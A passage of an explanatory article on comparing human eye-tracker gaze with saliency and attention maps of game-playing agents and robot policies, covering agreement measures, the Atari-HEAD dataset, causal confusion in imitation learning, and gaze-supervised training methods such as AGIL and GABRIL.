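# Human Gaze and the Attention of AI Agents

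## What is compared when an agent's attention is set beside a person's gaze

Researchers compare human gaze with machine attention using two records of the same image. One comes from an eye tracker and shows where a skilled person looked while playing a video game, driving a car or steering a robot. The other is an estimate of which parts of the image an AI agent relied on to choose its actions. Researchers use the comparison to look for faults in agents, and some also train agents until the two records resemble each other.

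*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares two heatmaps of a frame from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine among enemies while its oxygen runs down. One heatmap comes from the recorded gaze of skilled players. The other is a saliency map, which estimates how much each region of an input affects a model's output. The model here is an agent that learned Seaquest by trial and error. In the frame, an enemy is approaching from the left. The human map picks out the enemy, while the agent's map puts weight on the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen, which matters in the long run but is less urgent.

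Comparing an agent's attention map with a human gaze map raises three questions: whether the maps agree by some stated measure, whether the agent would play better if training pushed its map towards the human one, and whether agreement tells us anything about what the agent is trying to do. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one tells us very little about the others. For example, a goalkeeper and a striker both watch the ball, even though one is trying to stop a goal and the other is trying to score.

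### What an eye tracker records

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small pit in the retina that covers roughly the central 2 degrees of the visual field, according to *Quantifying gaze and mouse interactions on spatial visual interfaces*. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded people playing Atari games on a screen that spanned 44.6 by 28.5 degrees, so the fovea took in about a four-hundredth of it at a time. The eyes make up for this by jumping about three times a second. These jumps are called saccades, and the brief pauses between them, when most detail comes in, are called fixations. In this field, gaze means where the eyes point, and an eye tracker records it as a series of screen coordinates.

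Gaze is only part of attention. Psychologists call attention overt when the eyes move to its object and covert when they do not. According to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study covert attention systematically. He kept his eyes on a pinhole of light in a dark room and found he could still attend to a region elsewhere. In *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) asked people to stare at the centre of a screen and shift their attention between points in the periphery. They flashed probes at various places and measured how much the pupil constricted, since it constricts more when the flash falls where the person is attending. Attention moved more than 10 degrees and reached its target about 280 milliseconds after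 the cue. The eyes drifted by less than 0.3 degrees, so an eye tracker would have recorded almost nothing of the shift.

People doing skilled tasks have good reason to attend to things without looking directly at them. *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention* explains that drivers often have more relevant things around them than they have time to look at in turn, because each saccade briefly blurs vision and each fixation takes time to process. People who track several moving objects at once also tend to rest their eyes at a point in the middle of the group. In the experiment in *Eye fixation during multiple object attention is based on a representation*, that point never coincided with any of the tracked objects.

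Guo and colleagues assume that whatever a player looked at was important to the task, but that what the player ignored may have been important too. The first assumption is a little too strong. The object trackers were looking at empty space, and *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* explains that edges, contrast and motion draw the eyes automatically. Still, gaze is better evidence of what matters than of what doesn't, and this affects the choice of measure further down.

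### From gaze points to a heatmap

A list of coordinates cannot be laid over a saliency map directly, so researchers turn it into a heatmap by placing a Gaussian, a round bell-shaped bump, on each gaze point. For gaze points (xₖ, yₖ) the height at pixel (x, y) is

H(x, y) = Σₖ exp( −[(x − xₖ)² + (y − yₖ)²] / 2σ² ),

and dividing by the total makes the whole map sum to 1, so that it reads as a probability distribution over the image. The width σ is usually one degree of visual angle. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), whose survey of agreement measures is the standard reference, give two reasons for that width: it roughly matches what the fovea has in focus, and it absorbs the error of the tracker. At a distance of one σ from the gaze point the bump has fallen to 61 percent of its peak, and at two σ to 14 percent. The width is a choice, and the same survey found that it can change agreement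 scores considerably.

The comparison also depends on which moments of gaze are counted. A player remembers what was on the other side of the screen half a second ago, and often looks at things before they matter. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a method for training agents on gaze, therefore adds gaze points from neighbouring frames, past and future, with less weight and slightly more blur for more distant frames. In its Atari games, each frame of distance multiplies the weight by 0.7, so a look three frames away counts for about a third of a current one. Fixations last several frames, so their points add up, while saccades contribute little.

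Some comparisons use predicted human gaze because nobody viewed the images. Agents get into situations that good players never reach, so Guo and colleagues trained a network on recorded gaze to predict where a person would look in the agent's own frames. These predictions supplied the human gaze for the Seaquest comparison. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, and *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) likewise used a ready-made gaze predictor to label every frame. Predicted gaze can be accurate, but it includes the predictor's mistakes, which are likely to be worst in unfamiliar scenes, often the scenes of most interest.

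### Four machine quantities called attention

Human gaze is one kind of thing, but papers use the word "attention" for at least four different calculations in machines.

The gradient map is the oldest of the four. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image classifier and computed the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. A large derivative means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. For an agent, the score of an action replaces the class score. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, but the map tends to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular variant that the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes, uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It averages the gradients in each of the layer's channels to get a weight for that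 channel, adds up the channels using those weights, and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarser and smoother.

Perturbation maps replace the derivative with an experiment: spoil part of the image and see whether the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the version that much of the Atari work uses. It concerns the agent's policy, the function by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Write I for the frame and Φ(I, i, j) for the same frame with a soft-edged blur around the point (i, j). Write π(I) for the outputs of the policy network's last layer before the softmax, the step that converts raw scores into probabilities. The saliency of the point is

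S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖².

Suppose a game has three actions, and blurring the ball changes their raw scores from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1). The differences are 1, −1 and 0, so S = ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes nothing, S is 0 there. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 blurred copies and produces the map. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square would add edges and a colour that were never in the game, and the network might react to those. They object to gradients for a similar reason, since the change that moves the output most may be a speckle pattern that no real frame contains. If a blur adds the same amount to all three raw scores, S is above zero even though the action probabilities don't change.

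Activation maps show how strongly a network responds to each part of an unaltered image. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, passes the frame through layers of filters, and each filter produces a grid of responses. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) took the absolute value of every response in a layer and summed over the filters at each location. They also used "attention" for gradient maps. An activation map shows where a layer responds strongly, even if later layers discard that response, as they might with a flashing score counter. The map also depends on which layer is chosen. In a face-recognition network they examined, a middle layer responded most around the eyes, nose and lips, and a top layer responded to the whole face.

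Attention weights come from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each as a token (a list of numbers), and lets tokens draw information from one another. The attention weights set how much one token draws on each of the others. To compute them, the network compares a query vector q from the receiving token with a key vector kⱼ from each candidate. The weights are softmax(q·kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the vectors. They are positive and sum to 1, so the weights over the image patches can be displayed directly as a heatmap. Pani and Yang use them in a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their query summarizes the instruction and their keys come from the image patches. The map therefore shows which patches the instruction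 draws on in the last layer of the part that handles vision and language, before a further component produces the movements.

A fifth usage is largely unrelated to these. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) uses "model attention" to mean GPT-4o's answer to a prompt that asked it to predict visual attention in a scene. A model could answer that well from general knowledge about people and still use quite different regions in its own decisions.

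The four calculations can give different results for the same network on the same frame, so a finding that one of them matches human gaze does not mean the others do. Researchers also dispute whether any of them is faithful, meaning it shows what the model uses, or merely plausible, meaning it looks right to people.

### Two measures of agreement

Gaze agreement is the measured similarity between human gaze and a model's saliency map or attention weights. Two measures are common. Q is the human map and P is the model's, and each sums to 1 over the cells of the image.

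The correlation coefficient (CC) asks whether the two maps rise and fall together:

CC = Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √[ Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)² · Σᵢ (Qᵢ − Q̄)² ],

where P̄ and Q̄ are the averages. It is 1 for maps that match up to brightness and contrast, and 0 for maps with no linear relation. Swapping P and Q changes nothing.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from human to agent measures how badly the agent's map would serve as a stand-in for the human one:

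KL = Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ).

A score of zero means the maps are identical, and a higher score means a worse match. A tiny constant, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the Atari work, keeps the formula from dividing by zero.

A made-up Seaquest screen with four cells shows how differently the two behave. The player divides her gaze equally between two enemies. Agent A puts almost all its weight on the right-hand enemy, while Agent B spreads its weight equally over both enemies and the oxygen bar.

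| | Left enemy | Right enemy | Oxygen bar | Open water | CC with human | KL from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Agent A | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Agent B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

To compute the correlation, we first subtract the average of 0.25 from every cell. The human row becomes (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and A's becomes (−0.24, 0.72, −0.24, −0.24). The products of matching cells add up to 0.24, and the squares add up to 0.25 for the human and 0.69 for A, so the correlation is 0.24 / √(0.25 × 0.69) = 0.58. The same steps for B, using exact thirds, also give 0.58, so correlation does not distinguish the agent that missed an enemy from the agent that also watched the oxygen.

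KL can tell A and B apart. Cells where the human map is zero drop out of the sum, so B's weight on the oxygen bar raises its KL only indirectly, by leaving less weight for the enemies. Each enemy contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.33), for a total of 0.41. For A, the right-hand enemy contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.97) = −0.33 and the neglected one contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.96, for a total of 1.62. If A had given zero weight to the left enemy and the other two cells, its KL would have risen to about 17 while its correlation stayed at 0.58. The ranking reverses when the divergence is computed from agent to human with the same tiny constant, giving about 1.2 for A and 11.4 for B.

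Guo and colleagues chose the human-to-agent direction for this reason. A person may be attending covertly to the oxygen bar, so an agent should not be penalised for including it, whereas an agent that misses what the person looked at has probably missed something. The same behaviour appears in real data. Bylinskii and colleagues took human heatmaps for 300 photographs and blanked out a random quarter of the salient pixels. Correlation with the original fell only from 1.00 to 0.85, but KL rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map.

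Their baselines also help in interpreting scores. One person's heatmap had an average correlation of only 0.53 with the gaze of the other viewers, so an agent at 0.5 may be doing about as well as a second human would. A plain central blob, the same for every photograph, reached 0.38. Under KL, where lower is better, the blob (1.24) beat the person (6.19) because one person's map has near-zero values in many places where other people look. A claimed agreement therefore means little unless it beats the central blob. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran that check and found that all four of the models it trained stayed aligned with human gaze beyond what the blob explained. These figures come from people viewing pictures, though, and a demanding game constrains where people look more tightly.

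### Whose gaze: the Atari-HEAD recordings

Much of the research on game-playing agents uses one dataset, Atari-HEAD. Zhang and colleagues recorded four people playing 20 Atari games for 117 hours in all, using an eye tracker that took 1,000 samples a second. They recalibrated the tracker before every session, and its average error at the end of sessions was 0.4 degrees, under 1 percent of the screen. The dataset contains about 8 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples.

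Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, but in these sessions the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. A player who held a key down got a steady 20 frames a second. At full speed, a person's reaction lags the screen by a quarter of a second or more. In one Breakout example, the player saw that the paddle had to go left and pressed the key 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, later. A learning program would then pair "left" with the wrong frame. Full speed also leaves no time to look around. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, one player was watching a red car when a pink one hit the chicken. With the game paused, the player can take as long as the situation needs. One simple Frostbite frame took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took a string of fixations and 1,158 milliseconds.

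Scores rose as a result, with an average of 440 points in Breakout, against 32 for the human players in an earlier, widely cited comparison at full speed. In eight of the 20 games, the players came close to, equalled or beat world records. These scores are the basis for calling their gaze expert, but the label needs some care because the players were amateurs who knew the games. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020), which uses the same data, calls them novices. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that agents that simply copied the recorded actions played poorly. They suspected that the demonstrations were not so expert, and recorded their own set at 10 to 20 frames a second.

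"Expert" here describes how well people play when the game pauses until they act. That seems the fairer standard for an agent, which also decides frame by frame and has almost no reaction time. It is a worse guide to how skilled players use their eyes under pressure, because pausing gives them time to look at things they would not have time for at full speed.

### Copying an expert, and the brake light

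The main reason to want an agent to look where an expert looks is a known weakness of imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict the expert's action from an observation, but the training data don't record why the expert acted.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the trouble with two driving policies. Policy A sees the road and the dashboard. Policy B is identical, but a mask covers the dashboard. Both learn to match the human driver's recorded actions closely. On the road B drives well and A does not, because the dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. In the recordings that rule was nearly perfect. On the road it is useless, since A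 is now the one who has to brake first.

The light is a confounder because it accompanies the right action in training but does not make that action right. Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy relies on a confounder instead of the real cause of the expert's action, which here might be a pedestrian stepping out. It causes failures under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those met in training. Imitation learning itself produces this shift, because the policy's own choices, rather than the expert's, determine what it sees next. Causal confusion differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training, whereas Policy A does not competently pursue any goal.

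de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing a symbol for the previous action on each frame. In Pong the policy that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the policy that did not, and then scored worse when it actually played. They point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy with access to the car's past positions fitted the demonstrations better than one without, and had about twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4 on the study's measure. Ordinary validation on recorded data will not catch this, because the confounder is in the validation data too.

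*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the problem is not one of causality but a shift driven by feedback, in which a robot that has begun to brake keeps braking, and that the remedy is to measure the shift and correct for it. The problem remains under either description, and Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a "standing hazard". They count among its recent forms VLAs that barely respond to changes in the wording of their instructions. They also met it in their own work, when a small module meant to correct a robot policy's movements received those movements as an input and learned to cancel them and act on its own. They fixed this by removing the input, much as the mask removed the dashboard.

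Masking works when someone already knows which input is misleading, but with a raw camera image, usually nobody does. However, the human driver was probably looking at the pedestrian just before braking.

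## The case for training agents on human gaze

When a driver looks at a pedestrian and then brakes, behavioural cloning keeps the braking and discards the gaze. Researchers who train agents on gaze want to keep both. They argue that an action shows what the expert did, while gaze shows which part of the scene the expert was relying on at the time. The actions alone don't show whether the driver braked because of the pedestrian or the brake light.

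*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) made the argument early with an example from Seaquest. Two identical enemies are on the screen, one to the left of the submarine and one above it. The player moves left to go for the first or up to go for the second. The player's gaze explains this choice, which nothing about the enemies can explain.

Robot demonstrations have a similar gap. An instruction such as "bus the table" is given once, but the robot then has to choose one target after another. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of people doing this task with a remote-controlled robot. The operator's eyes settled near the next object a median of 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed, and near the place to put it 0.9 seconds before the gripper opened. So gaze often shows the next step before the robot completes it. In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026)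 describe the aim as learning why people act as well as what they do. Their robot policy predicts a gaze point, then uses it to choose a movement.

The other argument for training on gaze is that experts can provide it with little extra effort. Asking them at every step what mattered would be far too slow. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze "freely available" because experts look at things anyway. Someone still has to buy and calibrate a tracker, though, and the researchers had to tell participants to look only at the monitor and discard episodes in which they got distracted. They expect noisier gaze from experts who work in open surroundings, but their method still did reasonably well in two Atari games when only 20 percent of the gaze data was available.

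Gaze-supervised training uses recorded or predicted human gaze as an input, a mask or a term in the loss. The methods differ mainly in where the gaze enters, which matters a lot.

### Early methods: masks, dropout and a coverage penalty

AGIL uses predicted gaze to modify the agent's input. It trains one network on recorded gaze to predict a heatmap for each frame, and a second network to choose actions. The second network has two branches, one that takes the original frame and one that takes the frame multiplied pixel by pixel by the predicted heatmap, which darkens regions a player would probably ignore. The network averages the two branches and outputs a probability for each of the 18 Atari actions. Zhang and colleagues kept the unmasked branch because players remember things they are no longer looking at.

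They tested this on eight games. Accuracy at predicting held-out human actions rose from 46.0 to 61.6 percent in Seaquest and from 54.6 to 70.6 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, but barely changed in Freeway, where plain imitation already reached 96.7 percent. Game scores rose in all eight. The largest percentage gain was in Breakout, where the agent's score rose 1,144 percent, from 1.6 points to 19.9, still far below the best human score of 508.

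Gaze may not explain the whole improvement. While the agent plays, the mask comes from a network that sees only the game, not from a human. If the frames don't determine which enemy to attack, the predicted gaze can't either. The gaze network also received four frames and their motion, while the plain imitator received one frame, so the mask may have added information about movement. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) retrained AGIL with the ordinary image in both branches and found that it still beat plain imitation, so part of the gain came from having a bigger network.

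Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, avoided the bigger network. Dropout is a standard way to prevent overfitting, in which training switches off randomly chosen units so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Their gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) makes this rarer near the gaze point. With the gaze map G scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a maximum drop rate d, a unit at position (i, j) survives with probability

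K(i, j) = 1 − d·(1 − G(i, j)).

At the chosen setting, d = 0.7, a unit at the centre of gaze is always kept and a unit far from it is kept 30 percent of the time, so the network learns to work without the background.

They tried this in a driving simulator, training on two tracks and testing on those two and three new ones. It made little difference on the familiar tracks, but on the new ones the steering error was 23.5 percent lower than with ordinary dropout when a network predicted the gaze, and 28.3 percent lower with recorded gaze. When the network drove by itself among other cars, its overtaking attempts succeeded 88.9 percent of the time instead of 67.6 percent. Gains only on unfamiliar roads fit the argument, if the misleading features are in the background. The drawback is that the car also needs a gaze prediction on the road, because the network has learned to work with features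 weighted by gaze.

Saran and colleagues moved gaze into the loss, so the agent needs it only during training. Their coverage loss collapses the output of the network's last convolutional layer into a single map of scores fᵢ, and a softmax turns these into positive values f′ᵢ that sum to 1. The penalty is the KL divergence from human to agent, Σᵢ gᵢ ln(gᵢ / f′ᵢ), where gᵢ is the value of the human gaze map at cell i. Training minimizes a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual imitation loss. Cells the human didn't look at drop out of the KL sum, and Saran and colleagues describe them as carrying no penalty.

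The loss also penalizes attention to cells the human didn't view, because the values f′ᵢ have to sum to 1. Its derivative with respect to a raw score fᵢ is f′ᵢ − gᵢ. For an unviewed cell, gᵢ is 0, so the derivative is f′ᵢ, which is positive, and each training step pushes the score down. If the network puts a tenth of its map on such a cell, the derivative there is 0.1. The loss penalizes ignoring a viewed region much more heavily than attending to an unviewed one, but it is still lowest when the network's map exactly matches the human map.

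Saran and colleagues tested the coverage loss on 20 Atari games, with 15 minutes of demonstrations each. It raised the scores of behavioural cloning by 95 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for AGIL. They also repeated the test in which a symbol for the previous action appears on the frame. With the symbol, performance fell by 47.8 percent for plain imitation and by 34.0 percent for agents with the coverage loss. This was early evidence that gaze helps against causal confusion in particular, though much of the loss in performance remained.

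### GABRIL and its proof

GABRIL, the 2025 method from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, makes the same bet with a simpler loss and adds a theorem. The policy has two parts. An encoder ψ turns the observation o into a stack of feature grids, and a predictor f turns those into an action. A fixed recipe φ then turns the features into an activation map (the average absolute response at each location), applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Training minimizes

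L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²,

where L_BC is the ordinary imitation loss, gᵢ the gaze mask for frame i, N the number of frames and M the number of pixels in a mask. The second term is a squared difference, pixel by pixel. It directly rewards strong activation where the expert looked and weak activation everywhere else, and λ sets how much this counts. Once training is over, the agent needs no gaze.

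The theorem concerns robustness. Let S stand for the factors that ought to decide the action and T for the confounders, and let do(s, t) mean that someone steps in and sets them to the values s and t. A policy π is robust if changing the confounders alone leaves its behaviour the same:

P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′)) for all s, t and t′.

The key assumption is that the expert's gaze already has this property:

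P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)).

In the driving example, the driver would look at the same things whether the dashboard light was on or off. Suppose also that the activation map equals the gaze mask exactly, g = φ(ψ(o)), and that φ is invertible, so that one can recover the features from the map. Then ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g), and the action is f(φ⁻¹(g)), which depends on nothing except g. Call this function h(g). The rest takes one line:

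P(h(g) | do(s, t)) = ∫ P(h(g) | g) p(g | do(s, t)) dg = ∫ P(h(g) | g) p(g | do(s, t′)) dg = P(h(g) | do(s, t′)).

The middle step replaces t with t′, using the assumption about gaze. So if gaze does not change with the brake light, nothing computed from gaze alone can change with it.

The proof is correct, but no useful policy meets its conditions. A driver at a junction looks at the traffic light whether it is red or green. A policy computable from the gaze map alone would ignore the dashboard light, as the proof guarantees, but it also could not distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede most of this. They note that a policy that always outputs the same action is also robust, that a good encoder has to carry more than gaze, and that φ will therefore not be invertible in practice. They also acknowledge that even experts sometimes look at confounders.

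This concession weakens the argument more than it may seem to, because once the features hold anything beyond gaze, the theorem doesn't limit what else they hold, and that could include the state of the brake light. The recipe φ allows this because it uses only the average size of the responses at each location. Responses of 3 and −1 in two channels have the same average size as responses of 2 and 2, so the channels can encode the state of the light while the map stays the same. Even a faint activation can matter, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. The map also can't match the gaze mask exactly, since its softmax values sum to 1 across the grid while the mask peaks at 1 and spreads over many pixels. The theorem is a reason to try the loss, but experiments have to test whether it works.

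### How much GABRIL gained

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They trained each method eight times per game, both on the normal games and on versions with the previous action printed on the frame. They also reran the older gaze methods and OREO, which uses no gaze. OREO sorts image features into groups that tend to correspond to objects, and randomly blanks out whole groups during training so that the policy can't rely on any single one. The gains below are relative to plain behavioural cloning in the same version of the game, averaged over the games.

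| Method | Uses gaze | Normal games | With confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage loss | yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GMD | yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | no | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO and GABRIL | yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD and GABRIL | yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The coverage loss did far worse here than in its first tests, 1.4 percent compared with 95 percent. The demonstrations, games and tuning all differed, so it's hard to say why. One game with a tiny baseline can also dominate an average of percentage gains, as Breakout did under AGIL. The 179 percent in the GABRIL paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gains with those of other methods, and it does not follow from GABRIL's own rows in the results.

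GABRIL and OREO tied in the normal games, so a designer who only wanted better scores there didn't need gaze data. With the confounder, GABRIL did much better than OREO. Averaged across games, adding the confounder lowered scores by 30 percent for plain imitation, 31 percent for OREO and 22 percent for GABRIL. Gaze seems to help in the way its advocates say, but GABRIL still lost nearly three quarters as much as plain imitation, which is about what one would expect from a theorem whose conditions don't hold. In Demon Attack, for example, GABRIL's score fell from 1,123 to 437. Combining GABRIL with OREO or GMD helped in both settings, so the methods probably don't all fix the same fault.

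The driving test used CARLA, a realistic simulator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues picked ten tasks that looked especially prone to causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, totaling 71 minutes. GABRIL improved the driving score over plain imitation by 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 percent on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. It beat every other method tested, but the comparison left out OREO, which trained too slowly. Each method also got only one training run, which is weak evidence for a difference of this size. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that GABRIL does not address confusion over time, where a policy learns to repeat what it has just done.

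### Gaze as a hint for robot policies

Pani and Yang brought the idea to VLAs in March 2026. Instead of an activation map, their loss acts on the attention weights S that the instruction places on the image patches. They divide each camera image into 256 patches, let G be the share of gaze that falls on each patch, and minimize

L = L_action + λ · KL(G ‖ S).

The form is close to that of the coverage loss and the same derivative applies, so the gradient also pushes down attention to unviewed patches.

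The main test was LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a bowl from a described place and putting it on a plate. Gaze training raised average success from 82.0 to 90.8 percent. A third of the way through training, the gaze-trained policy was already ahead, with 62.6 percent against 58.1. A second VLA of a different design improved from 68.5 to 74.2 percent. Attention also moved towards gaze, as the ten patches with the most attention held 19 percent of the gaze before and 51 percent after. The improvement was quite uneven, though. In the part of LIBERO that tests spatial descriptions, success across ten tasks rose by 9.6 points, but two tasks account for about 8 of those points, and the gaze-trained policy did worse on two others.

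Because a predictor supplied the gaze, the policy learned nothing about why a particular expert made a particular movement. It learned where people generally look when they handle objects, which is less than the original argument would lead us to expect, though evidently still useful. When Pani and Yang tuned the predictor on the recorded gaze of people watching videos of the tasks, success on the spatial tasks was 94.8 percent, no better than the 95.5 percent before tuning. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used gaze recorded from the robot's operators, reports a rise in success from 48.1 to 58.6 percent over 18 real tasks. Pani and Yang also report gains on three physical tasks, but they write in the appendix that they have not yet evaluated the method on a physical robot, so their real-robot results are hard to use.

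Their most informative experiment varied λ, the strength of the gaze loss.

| Strength λ | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 41.6% |

The weight λ sets how much the action loss must fall to justify a given rise in the KL term. Suppose the robot would act better by attending to something people don't look at, such as the edge of its own gripper, and that doing so raises the KL term by 1. At λ = 0.001, this lowers the total loss if the action loss falls by more than 0.001. At λ = 10, the action loss has to fall by more than 10, which will hardly ever happen. A small λ therefore lets gaze determine the robot's attention only where the choice barely affects the action loss, while a large λ makes the robot follow gaze even where attending elsewhere would improve its actions.

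This fits the brake light example. In the recordings, the light and the pedestrian predict braking about equally well, so relying on either gives a similar imitation loss, and a slight nudge is enough to decide between them. A slight nudge also does little harm when the gaze is wrong or the robot needs something else. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as a soft bias, and their limited results support this. The collapse to 41.6 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because any extra loss at ten thousand times its best strength would probably overwhelm the task, even if its target were good. The result at 0.01 is stronger evidence, because the policy still learned the tasks as well as the baseline did but no longer benefited from gaze.

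Nobody seems to know in advance how strong a hint should be, either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the same loss for Atari and driving, but set its strength, λ, to 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving. Saran and colleagues list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation of their work.

### Drawing the gaze on the image

Zhou and colleagues drew a small cyan crosshair at the operator's gaze point on the head camera's image, instead of changing the loss. Their operators controlled a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker, and the VLA learned to predict their movements from the marked images. A separate small network learned to predict the gaze point from the last three frames and the instruction. When the robot worked alone, this network placed the crosshair, with an average error of about 10 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide.

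Over six real tasks with 50 attempts each, adding the crosshair raised mean success from 26.3 to 56.0 percent. The biggest gain was in putting a toilet roll on a spindle, from 18 to 72 percent, where the robot has to find a small target precisely. Catching a rolling ball went from 14 to 52 percent, while folding a towel hardly changed, from 42 to 44 percent. The policy with the crosshair was also less affected by a change in the scene. Removing the green backdrop used during data collection lowered success at stacking bowls from 72 to 66 percent with the crosshair, and from 38 to 22 percent for the ordinary policy.

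For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained the same VLA with Pani and Yang's loss, using recorded gaze. Average success was 33.3 percent. The loss helped on four tasks but lowered success at clearing the table from 16 to 8 percent and at folding the towel from 42 to 20 percent. Zhou and colleagues kept the loss strength from the original study, but the method is sensitive to that setting, so a different value might have worked better. Each policy also had only one training run, so some of the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

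A crosshair could help by improving what the policy learns during training or by marking the right place during use. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues trained the bowl-stacking policy with the mark, then removed it while the robot was working. Success fell from 72 to 58 percent, still well above the 38 percent of the policy trained without marks. Taken at face value, the policy kept more than half of the benefit without the mark. But with 50 attempts per condition, a gap of at least 14 points would occur by chance about one time in seven even if removing the mark had no effect. The policy's training also included no unmarked images, so the unfamiliar input could account for some of the drop.

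In another test, Zhou and colleagues left the bowls in place and changed the instruction from stacking the red ones to stacking the yellow ones. If a policy uses the instruction, its attention should move. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that is 0 for identical maps and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

| Policy | Shift in attention | Success, red bowls | Success, yellow bowls |
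|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | 0.047 | 40% | 36% |
| With gaze loss | 0.068 | 60% | 60% |
| With crosshair | 0.117 | 84% | 60% |

Responsiveness to instructions is a known weak point of VLAs, and both ways of using gaze improved it. The gaze-loss figure is perhaps more interesting, because that policy received the same image both times and only the words differed. With the crosshair, the gaze predictor also takes the instruction as input and can move the mark from a red bowl to a yellow one, so some of the crosshair's larger shift may just be the policy following the mark.

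## The case for checking agents against human gaze

Gaze can also be used to check an agent that never trained on it. To spot a problem in a saliency map, a reviewer needs some idea of which parts of the frame the agent should weight most. Reviewers usually rely on their own judgment, looking at a few frames and deciding whether the map makes sense. This is slow, and people can explain away almost any map. A skilled player's gaze provides an independent reference that a computer can compare with the agent's map on every frame.

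If skilled people mostly look at things that matter for what they do next, an agent that gives those things almost no weight has probably missed something. Comparing the human and agent attention maps also produces a number for each frame, so a reviewer who can't inspect every frame can start with those where agreement is lowest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a person may need to step in at such moments. The two maps don't have to be identical for this to work, as long as a large gap usually indicates a problem.

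### Agreement during training

In the founding study, Guo and colleagues trained 540 agents to play six Atari games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm for learning by trial and error from rewards. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the chance events of training, and in a setting called the discount factor. For each game, the researchers took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and compared the agents' perturbation maps of these frames with predicted gaze.

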